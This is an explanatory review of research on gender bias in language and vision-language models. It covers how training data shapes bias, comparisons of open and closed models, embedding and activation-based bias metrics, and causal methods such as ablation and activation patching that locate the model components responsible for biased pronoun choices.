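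Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing requires intervention during pre-training. That goes further than their evidence, because they observed standard later training and didn't test training designed to reduce bias. Bouchouchi and colleagues' training did reduce Llama's expressed bias.

The finding also seems to conflict with Gao and colleagues' suspicion that later training made hiring models favour women. Both could be right if a model learns which jobs are stereotypically female during pre-training and develops a general preference for women later. An auditor could check this by running the hiring test on a fully open model after each of its later training stages.

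### Retraining with different data

To test whether the training text caused a model's bias, researchers can change the text, train the model again and see whether the bias changes. This is a stronger test than finding a correlation between the text and the bias, which doesn't prove causation.

Biderman and colleagues used Pythia to test how pronouns in the training data affect gender bias. They resumed training from a checkpoint 7% before the end, using the same data in the same order but replacing masculine pronouns with feminine ones. They did this for four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. For the model with 1.4 billion weights, they also tried changing the last 21%. Starting from a checkpoint saved them from repeating the earlier training, and because they kept everything else the same, they could attribute a change in bias to the pronouns.

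Stereotyping fell in every model on a test that pairs pronouns with occupations. The largest model went from favouring stereotypes to favouring their opposites. Stereotyping scores also fell on a second test, which compares stereotyped sentences with less stereotyped ones, and general language performance declined only slightly.

Biderman and colleagues showed that pronouns in the training data affect measured bias, and that a bias can be changed late in pre-training, even if models acquire most of it early, as Yahia and colleagues found.

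The retrained models aren't necessarily fair, though. Replacing "he" with "she" leaves almost no masculine pronouns in the last part of training, so the data is still unbalanced. A model that chose "she" for every job would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of stereotypically male and female jobs, the same as a model with no gender preference. An auditor would need to look at the two groups of jobs separately to tell these models apart.

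Removing a source of training text can also have mixed effects. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models trained on different selections of data. Leaving out Reddit brought gender scores closer to 50% on both of their benchmarks, but moved race scores in opposite directions on the two.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Ten Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds, which set details such as the starting weights, had similar overall bias scores, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. But their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points. Yahia and colleagues had only one model for each selection of data, so the Reddit result needs repeating with several seeds.

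### Whether open models are more biased

In March 2024, the UN agency UNESCO published *Bias Against Women and Girls in Large Language Models*, a study of OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. All three linked women's names with words like "home" and "children", and men's with "business" and "salary". According to Workplace Insight's *UNESCO study reveals evidence of regressive stereotypes in LLMs* (2024), one model described women in domestic roles four times as often as men.

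GPT-3.5, the only closed model of the three, was the least biased. The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024) reports that UNESCO's researchers still praised the other two for being open source, arguing that people can work together to correct the bias in an open model.

The ranking is weak evidence about openness because age and training could explain the difference between the two models. GPT-2 is a base model from 2019, while GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT and had been further trained to follow instructions.

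The newer comparison by Jeong and colleagues includes much more similar models. One of its tests asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't answer, so the correct response is "unknown". The score runs from −100, for always choosing against the stereotype, to +100, for always following it. These are averages over several kinds of bias, including gender, and all the models except GPT-2 are instruction-trained:

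| Model | Weights | Bias score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | Open | 72.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | Open | 4.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Closed | 0.47 |
| GPT-5-mini | Closed | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | −4.17 |

GPT-2 is far more biased than any other model in the table, and the smallest Llama model also scores badly. But the best open models score as close to zero as the best closed ones, so UNESCO's ranking doesn't hold for open models in general.

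A score near zero can also hide a strong preference, because of how the researchers calculate it:

score = 100 × (1 − share of "unknown" answers) × (2 × share of other answers that follow the stereotype − 1)

Suppose one model answers all 100 questions and follows the stereotype in 80 of them. Its score is 60. A second model answers "unknown" to 95 questions and follows the stereotype in four of the other five, so its score is 3. Both models follow the stereotype in 80% of their answers other than "unknown".

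Jeong and colleagues found signs of this when their questions offered only two people to choose from. Stereotypes reappeared in several instruction-trained models, especially small ones. GPT-4o-mini, which often answered "unknown" in the first test, leaned towards the female option in the second.

UNESCO's point about collaboration is partly right. Outsiders can change an open model's behaviour, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did with Llama, and share the result. EleutherAI, the research group behind Pythia, has published one of the models with swapped pronouns for anyone to test. But it recommends using that model only to study the influence of gendered pronouns, so the release does not provide a repaired model for general use.

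There is less evidence that outsiders' corrections reach ordinary users. People who have downloaded the original model will keep using it unless they choose to replace it. The freedom to change a model also lets others make it worse. A company that runs a closed model can correct it for everyone at once, but outsiders depend on the company to do it.

### From open models to closed ones

A result from one open model may not apply to another, which makes it harder for auditors to use open models as stand-ins for closed ones. Gemma and Llama 3 came out in the same year and were similar in size, but only Gemma treated men and women differently in the care summaries, so an auditor who tested only Llama 3 would have missed the problem.

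When a base model and its instruction-trained version differ, Jeong and colleagues attribute the difference to the further training. They don't draw causal conclusions from differences between companies' models, which vary in design, data and training methods.

General patterns are more likely to carry over than particular scores. In the open models, instruction training changed the answers a great deal but left the activations similar overall. The researchers compared matching layers of base and instruction-trained models on a scale where 1 means that two models arrange the same inputs in equivalent ways. The five pairs with reported averages scored at least 0.94. The researchers take this as evidence that the training suppresses stereotypes without removing them, but the measure covers the activations as a whole, so a change specific to gender might barely affect it. Bouchouchi and colleagues'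 finding that gender associations survived in Llama's activations is more direct evidence.

GPT-4o-mini's answers fit the same pattern, since it looked less neutral when it couldn't decline to choose than when it could. It is therefore plausible that instruction training had a similar effect on this model, but confirming that would require access to its activations.

It's harder to say whether the results apply to the strongest closed models. The recent closed models in the comparison were OpenAI's "mini" and Google's "Flash" versions, and none came from Anthropic. Yahia and colleagues' training study included no models above 13 billion weights because of limited hardware. Extrapolating from size is also risky, because larger Pythia models were more biased on the sentence-comparison test, while the larger instruction-trained models in Jeong and colleagues' study were generally closer to neutral.

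An auditor can still use open models to decide what to look for in a closed one. For example, Gemma tends to describe the document when the patient is a woman, and an auditor can easily check for this pattern from outputs alone. Rickman's synthetic notes contain no real person's records, so an auditor could send them to a closed model and count the same words.

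## Measuring gender associations inside a model

An auditor with white-box access can measure encoded bias directly. The usual method, which is older than today's language models, is to find a gender direction and check where a supposedly neutral word or sentence falls along it. Researchers disagree about how well this predicts what a model will write.

### Gender as a direction between words

A word embedding is a table that gives each word a fixed list of numbers, called a vector. Language models start with a table like this. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) studied a popular embedding that was built from Google News articles and gives each word 300 numbers.

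Subtracting one word's vector from another's captures how the two words differ. In this embedding, "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen", which is reasonable, but also to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker".

The researchers used "she" minus "he" as a gender direction and measured where occupations lay along it. Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were nearest the "she" end, and maestro and skipper nearest the "he" end. These positions had a correlation of 0.51 with American crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each job was, so the direction reflects stereotypes that people recognise, though imperfectly.

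A single pair of words is unreliable because words have several meanings ("man" is also a verb and an exclamation). Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore took ten pairs, including "mother" and "father", and computed the direction that their differences had most in common. They then averaged how strongly occupations lined up with it:

direct bias = (1/|*N*|) Σ<sub>*w*</sub> |cos(*w*, *g*)|

Here *g* is the gender direction, *N* is the set of words that ought to be neutral, and the cosine is 1 or −1 for vectors on the same line and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average for 327 occupations was 0.08. A random direction would average about 0.05 if the vectors were spread evenly through 300 dimensions, so the typical occupation leans toward one gender only slightly more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues nevertheless take the average as confirmation that many occupations have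 a substantial gender component. The stereotypes are clearest in the occupations with the most extreme values.

A score of zero isn't necessarily neutral, either. Even the word "male" fell on the female side of zero, though not as far as "female" did. This may be because people write "male nurse" more often than "female nurse". Comparing words with each other is safer than relying heavily on the sign of one score.

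### Do biased vectors produce biased behaviour?

Bolukbasi and colleagues warned, in a hypothetical example, that a search engine using these vectors might rank John's web page above Mary's otherwise identical page when someone searches for a computer science student. Many researchers then worked to reduce bias in embeddings, assuming that this would make applications fairer. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) wrote that they knew of no study that had confirmed this assumption.

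They tested it with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares two sets of target words, such as career and family words, by their closeness to male and female words. For each target word *t*:

*s*(*t*) = average cos(*t*, male words) − average cos(*t*, female words)

effect size = [average *s* for career words − average *s* for family words] / standard deviation of *s*

The researchers made many versions of each embedding, some less biased than the original and some more. They built a working system on each version and checked whether a higher WEAT score went with more biased behaviour. One kind of system identified whom a pronoun refers to, such as whether "she" can refer to the farmer in a sentence about a nurse and a farmer. The other detected hate speech in English and Spanish.

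In most conditions they found no correlation, or a negative one. The clearest exception was a moderate positive correlation on the pronoun task with one of the two types of embedding. They advised researchers to test applications directly rather than rely on internal measures.

The word lists explain part of this result. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that the WEAT lists covered things like maths and the arts, whereas the pronoun test was about jobs. They repeated the experiment with 45 versions of each embedding:

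| Words used for the internal measure | Correlation with bias on the pronoun task |
| --- | --- |
| Original WEAT lists | −0.22 to 0.11 |
| Jobs and pronouns from the task itself | 0.83 to 0.91 |

The experimental design made this large change more likely. Katô and Miyao had also used the job words to push the bias of the embeddings up and down, so the internal score and the behaviour were responding to the same deliberate change. Matching the words didn't help much with hate speech, where the correlations for gender ran from −0.14 to 0.33. They suggest that this is because a hateful word doesn't always make a tweet hate speech, so the vector of a single word is less useful for predicting the answer. Even an embedding with a WEAT score of zero left a noticeable gap on the pronoun task.

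Results for language models were also mixed. Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022) compared 19 models in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* and found that internal and output measures correlated poorly. When they switched the internal measure to toxic words, its correlation with gender differences in the toxicity of generated text rose from 0.21 to 0.91. On two tests of software that detects toxic language, the correlations were still only 0.04 and 0.17.

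The test sentences matter as well as the word lists. In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) studied models that predict a person's occupation from a biography. An internal measure correlated with the models' bias when it was computed on those biographies, but barely did when it was computed on a different set of sentences. Their more basic objection is that it isn't clear who is worse off when male names are closer to "career" in a vector space, whereas the harm is obvious when a CV filter rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

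### Finding the direction in a language model

In a language model, a word has no single vector after the lookup table, because its activation depends on the layer and on the words before it. An auditor therefore has to find a separate gender direction for each layer. Bouchouchi and colleagues did this as follows:

1. Run the model on *K* contrasting pairs, such as "woman" and "man", and record the activations *h* at the chosen layer.
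2. Subtract the male activation from the female one in each pair, and average the differences:

   *d* = (1/*K*) Σ<sub>*k*</sub> [*h*(female<sub>*k*</sub>) − *h*(male<sub>*k*</sub>)]

3. Multiply *d* by the inverse of *C*, the covariance matrix of the differences. This gives less weight to directions in which the pairs disagree with one another.
4. Divide by the length of the result, so that the gender direction *v* has length one:

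   *v* = *C*<sup>−1</sup>*d* / ‖*C*<sup>−1</sup>*d*‖

5. Run the model on a neutral sentence and project its last activation onto *v*, by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products:

   gender score = *h*(sentence) · *v*

Suppose that each activation had only two numbers, and that "woman" minus "man" was (2, 5) and "she" minus "he" was (4, 3). The average difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Without the covariance step, dividing by this length gives the gender direction, (0.6, 0.8). If the activation for "My friend is a nurse" is (2, 1), its score is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0, on the female side. An activation of (1, −2) for the electrician would score −1.0, on the male side. The arithmetic is the same in Llama-3.1-8B, but each activation has 4,096 numbers.

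To get one score per job, the researchers averaged over six neutral openings, such as "My friend" and "Someone I know". They then measured how far apart the jobs were:

encoded polarisation = standard deviation of the jobs' scores / average length of the activations

The division is there because activations tend to get longer in later layers, which would otherwise look like growing bias.

Jobs spread out somewhat along any direction, so the score needs a baseline. Bouchouchi and colleagues drew 200 random directions at each layer, calculated the same score for each, and took the range containing the middle 95% of those scores. A score above that range is unlikely to be due to chance.

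Beating random directions is a fairly weak test, though. A direction for "works outdoors" would probably pass it too, and would also put electricians and nurses on opposite sides. The researchers partly addressed this by running the same test on months, languages, diseases and colours, which have little to do with gender. The results for these stayed close to the random range, while those for professions and sports were well above it. The direction is therefore unlikely to separate just any set of words, but it could still reflect some other property that differs between jobs. Changing the activations and observing the output is a better test of that.

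### Comparing activations with answers to the same prompts

The main improvement in Bouchouchi and colleagues' study is that they used identical prompts for the internal and output measures. They tested instruction-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B on 14 professions, 16 sports and the four control subjects. Each model wrote 60 continuations per job, ten for each opening, and a larger Llama model labelled their gender by explicit signs such as pronouns, not by names or stereotypes. The expressed bias of a job is:

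bias = (female − male) / (female + male + neutral)

Llama scored −0.90 for "electrician". Three female and 57 male continuations would give that figure, since (3 − 57) / 60 = −0.90. To summarise a whole subject, the researchers measured how far each job lies from the average job:

expressed polarisation = average of |bias − *μ*| / (1 + |*μ*|)

Here *μ* is the average bias across the jobs. Because the polarisation score subtracts *μ*, a model that writes "he" for everyone scores zero. The score therefore measures stereotypes about particular jobs but not a general preference for men, so an auditor would need to report *μ* as well.

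Before any correction, the jobs with the most female activations were also the ones Llama most often associated with women in its continuations. This correlation was high from the earliest layers but close to zero for the control subjects.

The fine-tuning against stereotypes mentioned earlier trained each model on more than 12,000 examples from existing bias datasets. Llama's score for "electrician" moved from −0.90 to −0.17, and its results on two tests of general ability hardly changed. Mistral improved less. However, Llama's internal representations of the jobs moved only slightly closer together, and their encoded polarisation stayed above the random range. The fine-tuned model's activations still predicted the stereotypes the original model had expressed.

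Part of the improvement in the outputs came from neutral answers, which can hide a remaining stereotype, as in the earlier output tests. A score of −0.17 could come from 2 female, 12 male and 46 neutral continuations. Six out of seven electricians with a stated gender would then still be men.

To check whether the model used the encoded associations, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the gender direction from every activation as the model ran, a form of ablation:

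new *h* = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

In the two-number example, the nurse's activation changes from (2, 1) to (0.8, −0.6), which has a gender score of zero. The table gives the effect on Llama's expressed polarisation, along with the effect of fine-tuning on longer texts.

| What Llama wrote | What the researchers changed | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continuations about professions, original model | Removed the gender direction | 0.44 | 0.08 |
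| Continuations with an instruction asking for stereotypes, fine-tuned model | Removed the gender direction | 0.39 | 0.11 |
| Short texts for English learners | Fine-tuned the model | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Bedtime stories | Fine-tuned the model | No reduction | No reduction |

The drop from 0.44 to 0.08 is good evidence that Llama relies on something along this direction when it picks a gender. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also removed random directions, which they used only as a baseline for the encoded scores. Removing this direction everywhere may also weaken the model's ability to express gender at all, which matters for anyone who wants to use removal as a remedy.

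The result with the instruction is easier to over-interpret. The researchers told the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have spoken in the 1950s, "reflecting common gender roles of the time", and the stereotypes came back. So fine-tuning hadn't erased the model's knowledge of them. But a model could know what people thought in the 1950s and still treat everyone equally, and a novelist or historian might want that knowledge. I worry more about stereotypes that return without such an instruction.

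The bedtime stories are such a case, because the prompt only named a profession and fine-tuning still made no difference. The published examples suggest a possible reason. Before fine-tuning, Llama's text for English learners introduced "Emily, a librarian". Afterwards it explained what librarians do and called them "they". A story needs a main character, who usually gets a pronoun, so gender is harder to avoid. If this is right, fine-tuning mostly taught the model to leave out gender where it could, and an auditor who tested only short continuations would have overestimated the improvement.

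### Why this correlation is stronger than earlier ones

Bouchouchi and colleagues say their results differ from earlier work because they used the same prompts for both measurements. Katô and Miyao's results support that explanation, but two other differences probably matter as much.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues fed embeddings into a separate system and trained it for a new task. That training could teach the system to ignore a bias in the embeddings or to add a new one. Llama's continuations, by contrast, are computed directly from the measured activations. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes a similar split between studies. Some that fine-tuned models for a task found weak links between internal and output bias, while others that only prompted models found stronger links.

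The two studies also made different comparisons. Cao and colleagues asked whether models with more encoded bias behave worse than other models, while Bouchouchi and colleagues asked which jobs a given model stereotypes. Activations can rank jobs within a model well even if they rank models poorly. In the fine-tuning experiment, for example, the original and fine-tuned versions of Llama had fairly similar encoded bias but very different expressed bias. Anyone comparing two products by their encoded polarisation alone could easily misjudge which one behaves worse.

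The strength of the correlation is also uncertain because it was measured on only 14 professions. With so few, a measured correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The list includes several extreme cases, such as secretary and butcher, which make a high correlation easier to get than it would be among jobs like accountant or pharmacist. All three models are small, with seven to nine billion weights, and date from 2023 and 2024. Larger models plausibly encode gender similarly, but these experiments can't confirm it. The experiments also cover only English and two genders.

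### Images in which the gender isn't visible

A model's activations can even lean toward one gender while its answers lean toward the other. Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, studied four open-weight models that answer questions about images. They generated 60 pictures of workers in each of 15 occupations, with no face or with their features hidden, and a person discarded any picture that revealed the worker's gender.

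When the researchers asked for a description, three of the models almost never mentioned gender. When they asked for a one-word guess, the models mostly said "male", even for jobs that women dominate:

| Occupation | Women among US workers | Qwen2-VL guessed female | Qwen2.5-VL guessed female | LLaVA guessed female | InternVL guessed female |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Firefighter | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
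| Florist | 66% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% |
| Nurse | 87% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% |
| Hairdresser | 92% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% |
| Babysitter | 93% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 17% |
| Makeup artist | 98% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% |

These models split an image into patches and process each patch much like a token of text. To measure encoded gender, Marin-Llobet and colleagues converted each patch's activation into the same space as the model's word vectors. They then found its 20 nearest neighbours in a list of 21 female and 21 male words:

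patch score = (female neighbours − male neighbours) / 20

A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores 0.4. The image's score is the average of its strongest 5% of patch scores. Pictures without people scored almost exactly zero, and adding a man or a woman to the same kitchen moved the score in the expected direction. Pink scrubs more than doubled the female score for nurses compared with blue ones.

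The activations for florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers leaned female in the middle layers, although the models' combined guesses were mostly male. The female signal then faded towards the last layer, while the male signal for jobs like firefighter held steady or grew. The base version of Qwen2-VL showed a milder form of the same pattern, so instruction training probably strengthened the pattern rather than created it.

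Two interventions on Qwen2-VL suggest that the gender signal in the middle layers affects the model's answers. Removing a gender direction at one layer cut the share of female guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%, though the test used only 20 images. Adding a female direction raised the share from about 22% to 100% across three occupations. Adding a random direction of the same size, a control that the Llama ablation lacked, changed the share by only a few points.

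Marin-Llobet and colleagues interpret the fading as suppression of the female signal. I'm less sure, because by the late layers the model may already have passed the information from the image patches to the tokens that produce the answer, so a weaker signal in the patches wouldn't matter much. The researchers haven't identified which components cause the fading.

The guesses also fit the rough formula from the hiring tests, a general tilt plus a stereotype effect. Across the 15 occupations, Qwen2-VL's female guesses have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the real share of women, so the model distinguishes between jobs. It also has a strong tilt towards "male", which outweighs a moderate female association for hairdressers but not a stronger one for makeup artists. On this reading, encoded gender helps an auditor predict which jobs get more female guesses, but not whether the model will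 guess "male" or "female" more often for a given job.

The researchers acknowledge that forcing a model to guess isn't a realistic use. They are more concerned about software that reuses a model's activations, for example to search or rank images, without having the model generate an answer. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that internal bias carries over into search results in models such as CLIP, which place images and text in a shared space so that software can match them.

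In a preliminary test of this kind, Marin-Llobet and colleagues searched a small reference set for the pictures most similar to the ambiguous pictures of florists. Roughly 70–80% of the matches showed women, even though the models had guessed that most of the florists were men. The women in the reference set were mostly indoors and the men outdoors, so the setting may explain some of the matches. Still, an auditor checking an image search tool should measure the vectors the tool uses for search, because the model's stated guesses could suggest a bias in the wrong direction.

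## Finding which internal parts cause a biased answer

When a model screens a résumé from someone called Emily, its activations probably encode that Emily is usually a woman's name, because the model might have to write "she" later. A classifier could therefore read gender from the activations even if gender doesn't affect whether the model recommends an interview. The classifier may also have learned coincidences in its own training data, as Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*.

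To test whether the model uses the information, researchers swap activations between two runs:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that" and record the probabilities of "he" and "she".
2. Run it on "The man said that" and save the value that one internal part computes.
3. Run the nurse sentence again, but give that part the saved value.

If "he" becomes more likely in the third run, the part can influence the pronoun, since nothing else about the input changed. This method is called activation patching. Removing a whole gender direction, as Bouchouchi and colleagues did with Llama, also tests whether a model uses gender information, but it doesn't show which parts supply that information.

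### Attention heads and neurons

Each layer of a language model adds two kinds of output to a token's activation:

new activation = old activation + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

An attention head brings in information from the current and earlier tokens, in proportions called attention weights. The feed-forward network processes each token separately. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), explains that researchers can separate the contributions of individual parts because their outputs are added together.

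The last word of "The nurse said that" has no gender, so attention heads have to move any information about the nurse to it. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total.

A neuron is a smaller unit. Vig and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single number in an activation, while the survey uses it to mean a unit inside the feed-forward network, so neuron counts from different papers may not be comparable.

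### Total, direct and indirect effects

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a particular intermediate step. For example, a drug might affect people's health directly, and also indirectly by giving them headaches for which they take aspirin. Vig and colleagues used this method to measure how much of a sentence's effect on a model's choice of pronoun passes through a particular internal part of the model.

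For the nurse sentence, they measured bias as a ratio:

*y* = P(he) / P(she)

A ratio of 1 means no preference. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the calculation:

| Sentence | Value given to the part being tested | P(he) | P(she) | *y* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The nurse said that | From the nurse run | 10% | 40% | 0.25 |
| The man said that | From the man run | 40% | 10% | 4.00 |
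| The man said that | From the nurse run | 36% | 12% | 3.00 |
| The nurse said that | From the man run | 25% | 20% | 1.25 |

The total effect is the proportional change in the ratio when "man" replaces "nurse" and the model runs normally:

total effect = 4.00 / 0.25 − 1 = 15

The direct effect is the change when the sentence switches to "man" but the part keeps its value from the nurse run. It measures everything that doesn't pass through the part:

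direct effect = 3.00 / 0.25 − 1 = 11

The indirect effect is the change when the sentence still says "nurse" and only the part takes its value from the man run:

indirect effect = 1.25 / 0.25 − 1 = 4

In this example, the part alone makes the ratio five times as high, enough to make "he" more likely than "she". The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here, but they don't always, because parts of a model can interact.

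In a real example from the study, changing "nurse" to "man" raised the probability of "he" from 3.1% to 31.5% and lowered that of "she" from 22.4% to 2.4%. The total effect was about 93. For jobs stereotyped as male, the researchers replaced the job with "woman" and inverted the ratio. They then averaged the effects over many sentences.

### What carried the effect in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues studied attention heads using sentences with two people, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and swapped only the attention weights, so the test covered only which words each head attended to.

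In GPT-2 small, swapping the weights of ten attention heads had as much effect as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5, near the middle of the model. One head in layer 5 attended from the pronoun to the person who fitted the stereotype, and another attended to the words after the mention of that person. A head in layer 4 attended to the other person.

These results come from the 87 examples, out of 160, in which this model's bias was clearest. The researchers had dropped examples with a negative total effect and the weakest quarter of the rest. The average total effect was 0.25 on the remaining examples but 0.12 on all 160. The most influential heads were largely the same across different versions of the dataset, though, so the selection probably didn't create the pattern.

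Vig and colleagues swapped neuron values at the job word in 2,873 sentences like the nurse example. Swapping about 4% of the neurons matched the effect of swapping all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the lookup table or the first layer.

Replacing the lookup-table values for "nurse" with those for "man" is almost the same as changing the word in the sentence, so a large effect there is expected. It doesn't show where the model turns a job into a stereotype.

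An auditor who tests neurons only one at a time can also miss most of their combined effect. In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects added up to only 4.0, while swapping them all together had an effect of 112.3. The attention heads acted more independently, and their separate effects added up to nearly their combined effect.

A more basic problem is that "man" is male by definition, so a part that helps the model write "he" after "the man" will score highly in this test, even though "he" is correct English there. The test therefore finds parts that carry gender information, some of which may have little to do with stereotypes about nurses.

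When the researchers replaced the job title with "person" and measured the probability of "they", the effect in GPT-2 medium was spread much more evenly across the layers. The researchers suggest that the model hadn't learned a distinct representation of gender-neutral references. But the test doesn't distinguish singular "they" from plural "they".

### Fine-tuning only the responsible heads

If a few attention heads cause the bias, retraining only those heads might reduce it with less damage to the rest of the model. Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023) tried this with GPT-2 small in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*.

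They first used three methods to look for attention heads whose output at the last word affected the choice of pronoun. The first, causal mediation analysis, ranked the heads one by one. The second removed connections between parts of the model and kept those that mattered. The third, their own DiffMask+, learned which heads to swap together while changing the model's other predictions as little as possible.

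Five heads were in the top ten for all three methods. Two random sets of ten would share fewer than one head on average, so the methods agree well. But all three methods used the same sentences. They also mostly found heads in the last layers, whereas Vig and colleagues had found them in the middle layers.

Chintam and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of the model on sentences with equal numbers of masculine and feminine pronouns. The three bias columns in the table give the share of cases where the model preferred the stereotyped version, so 0.50 means no overall preference. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

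| Parts fine-tuned | CrowS-Pairs (varied stereotypes) | WinoBias (jobs and pronouns) | Sentences used to find the heads | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 23.69 |
| Whole model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 34.16 |
| Ten random heads | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 27.72 |
| All heads in the last four layers | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 26.67 |
| Ten heads found by mediation analysis | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 27.62 |
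| Ten heads found by DiffMask+ | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 27.84 |

The chosen heads improved results on CrowS-Pairs, while random heads did not. On WinoBias, the chosen heads did slightly worse than random ones, and the last four layers did better than either. Even on the sentences used to find the heads, the model still favored the stereotyped pronoun 81% of the time.

Perplexity rose by about 17%, although the researchers describe the loss in general language ability as minimal. Fine-tuning the whole model raised perplexity by 44%. Fine-tuning random heads raised it about as much as fine-tuning the chosen ones, so the smaller rise came from training fewer parts rather than from finding the right ones.

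### Is the most sensitive layer the best one to change?

In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (September 2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues gave eight models photographs of people at work and asked questions such as "Is there a female nurse in the photo?", then asked again with the gender swapped. While a model answered the second question, they moved one layer's activations 40% of the way back to their values from the first question.

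The later language layers were generally the most sensitive. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the last language layer accounted for 65% of the total effect on one set of photographs, compared with about 34% for the image-processing layers. But the pattern depended on the question. In InstructBLIP-7B, the image layers had the largest effect when the question didn't name an occupation and almost none when it did.

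Much of this may not be bias. If the photo shows a woman, a model should say yes to "female nurse" and no to "male nurse", so even a perfectly fair model would have a large total effect. The experiment mainly shows which layers affect how a model answers a question about gender.

The researchers next weakened the feed-forward networks in six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B and measured how far a bias score improved:

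| Layer weakened by 30% | Indirect effect in the swap test | Improvement in bias score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First language layer | −0.038 | 0.043 |
| Middle language layer | −0.069 | 0.003 |
| Last language layer | −0.076 | 0.182 |
| First image layer | −0.039 | 0.183 |
| Middle image layer | −0.040 | 0.160 |
| Late image layer | −0.040 | 0.161 |

The middle language layer had the second-largest effect in the swap test, but weakening it did almost nothing. Across the six layers, the correlation between the effects of swapping and weakening was only 0.33. Six layers are too few for a reliable correlation, and Zhao and colleagues warn that weakening the image layers may simply have made the model worse at processing images. Still, the middle language layer shows that a sensitive layer is not always a good place to intervene.

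### When a stereotype competes with the text

The pronoun tests on GPT-2 gave the model no information about the nurse's gender. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, June 2026) studies what happens when the text does provide a pronoun. A typical example introduces a technician as "they", mentions a customer as "she", and then needs a pronoun for the technician.

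"They" is correct. A model that repeats the most recent pronoun will write "she", and one that follows the stereotype of a technician will write "he". An auditor can therefore use the answer to distinguish correct use of the text from repetition and stereotyping.

The researchers trained a method to find a smaller set of directions to swap for each of the three processes, instead of swapping whole activations. All three processes could change the pronoun in each of the six models they tested this way. They then used a weighted combination of the processes to predict the pronoun probabilities of ten models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights.

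The predictions were 91.5% to 99.5% similar to the models' real probabilities, but simpler versions also scored well, so these scores are less conclusive than they seem. Leaving out repetition and stereotyping lowered similarity only from 97.0% to 94.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but from 91.5% to 70.0% for Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen2.5-7B result is much stronger evidence that these two processes matter.

The directions for stereotyping and for correct use of the text behaved alike when the researchers tried them on new types of examples, while those for repetition behaved differently. Trinley and colleagues conclude that the first two share a route that retrieves a pronoun connected with the job. Blocking this route to correct bias could therefore also stop a model from using the pronoun the text gives for a person, causing misgendering.

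Switching off 11 heads identified as part of this route in OLMo-2-7B cut its accuracy from 80% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads made no difference. But in Llama-3.1-8B, switching off the chosen heads had no more effect than switching off random ones. Each test used only 50 examples, and the researchers didn't check whether switching off these heads also reduced stereotyped answers, so the evidence for a shared route is indirect.

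### Do the locations stay the same?

Knowing where a bias arises in a model is much less useful to an auditor if the location changes with the wording of a prompt or after routine fine-tuning. The two GPT-2 studies reported different locations, but they tested different things. Vig and colleagues changed which words the attention heads attended to in sentences with two people, while Chintam and colleagues changed the heads' outputs at the end of sentences with one person. Both sets of heads could contribute to biased answers at different stages.

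Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) compared wordings more directly in *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*. They looked for the connections between parts of GPT-2 and Llama 2 that matter most for bias, using a fast approximation instead of swapping each connection. The most important connections for gender bias overlapped substantially between "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and a similar sentence about a miracle and praise. There was very little overlap between two wordings for nationality bias.

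This is mildly encouraging for gender, but the two gender sentences have almost the same structure. Chandna and colleagues also found that important connections changed after fine-tuning, even on unrelated text by Shakespeare, but their reported results for this are about nationality.

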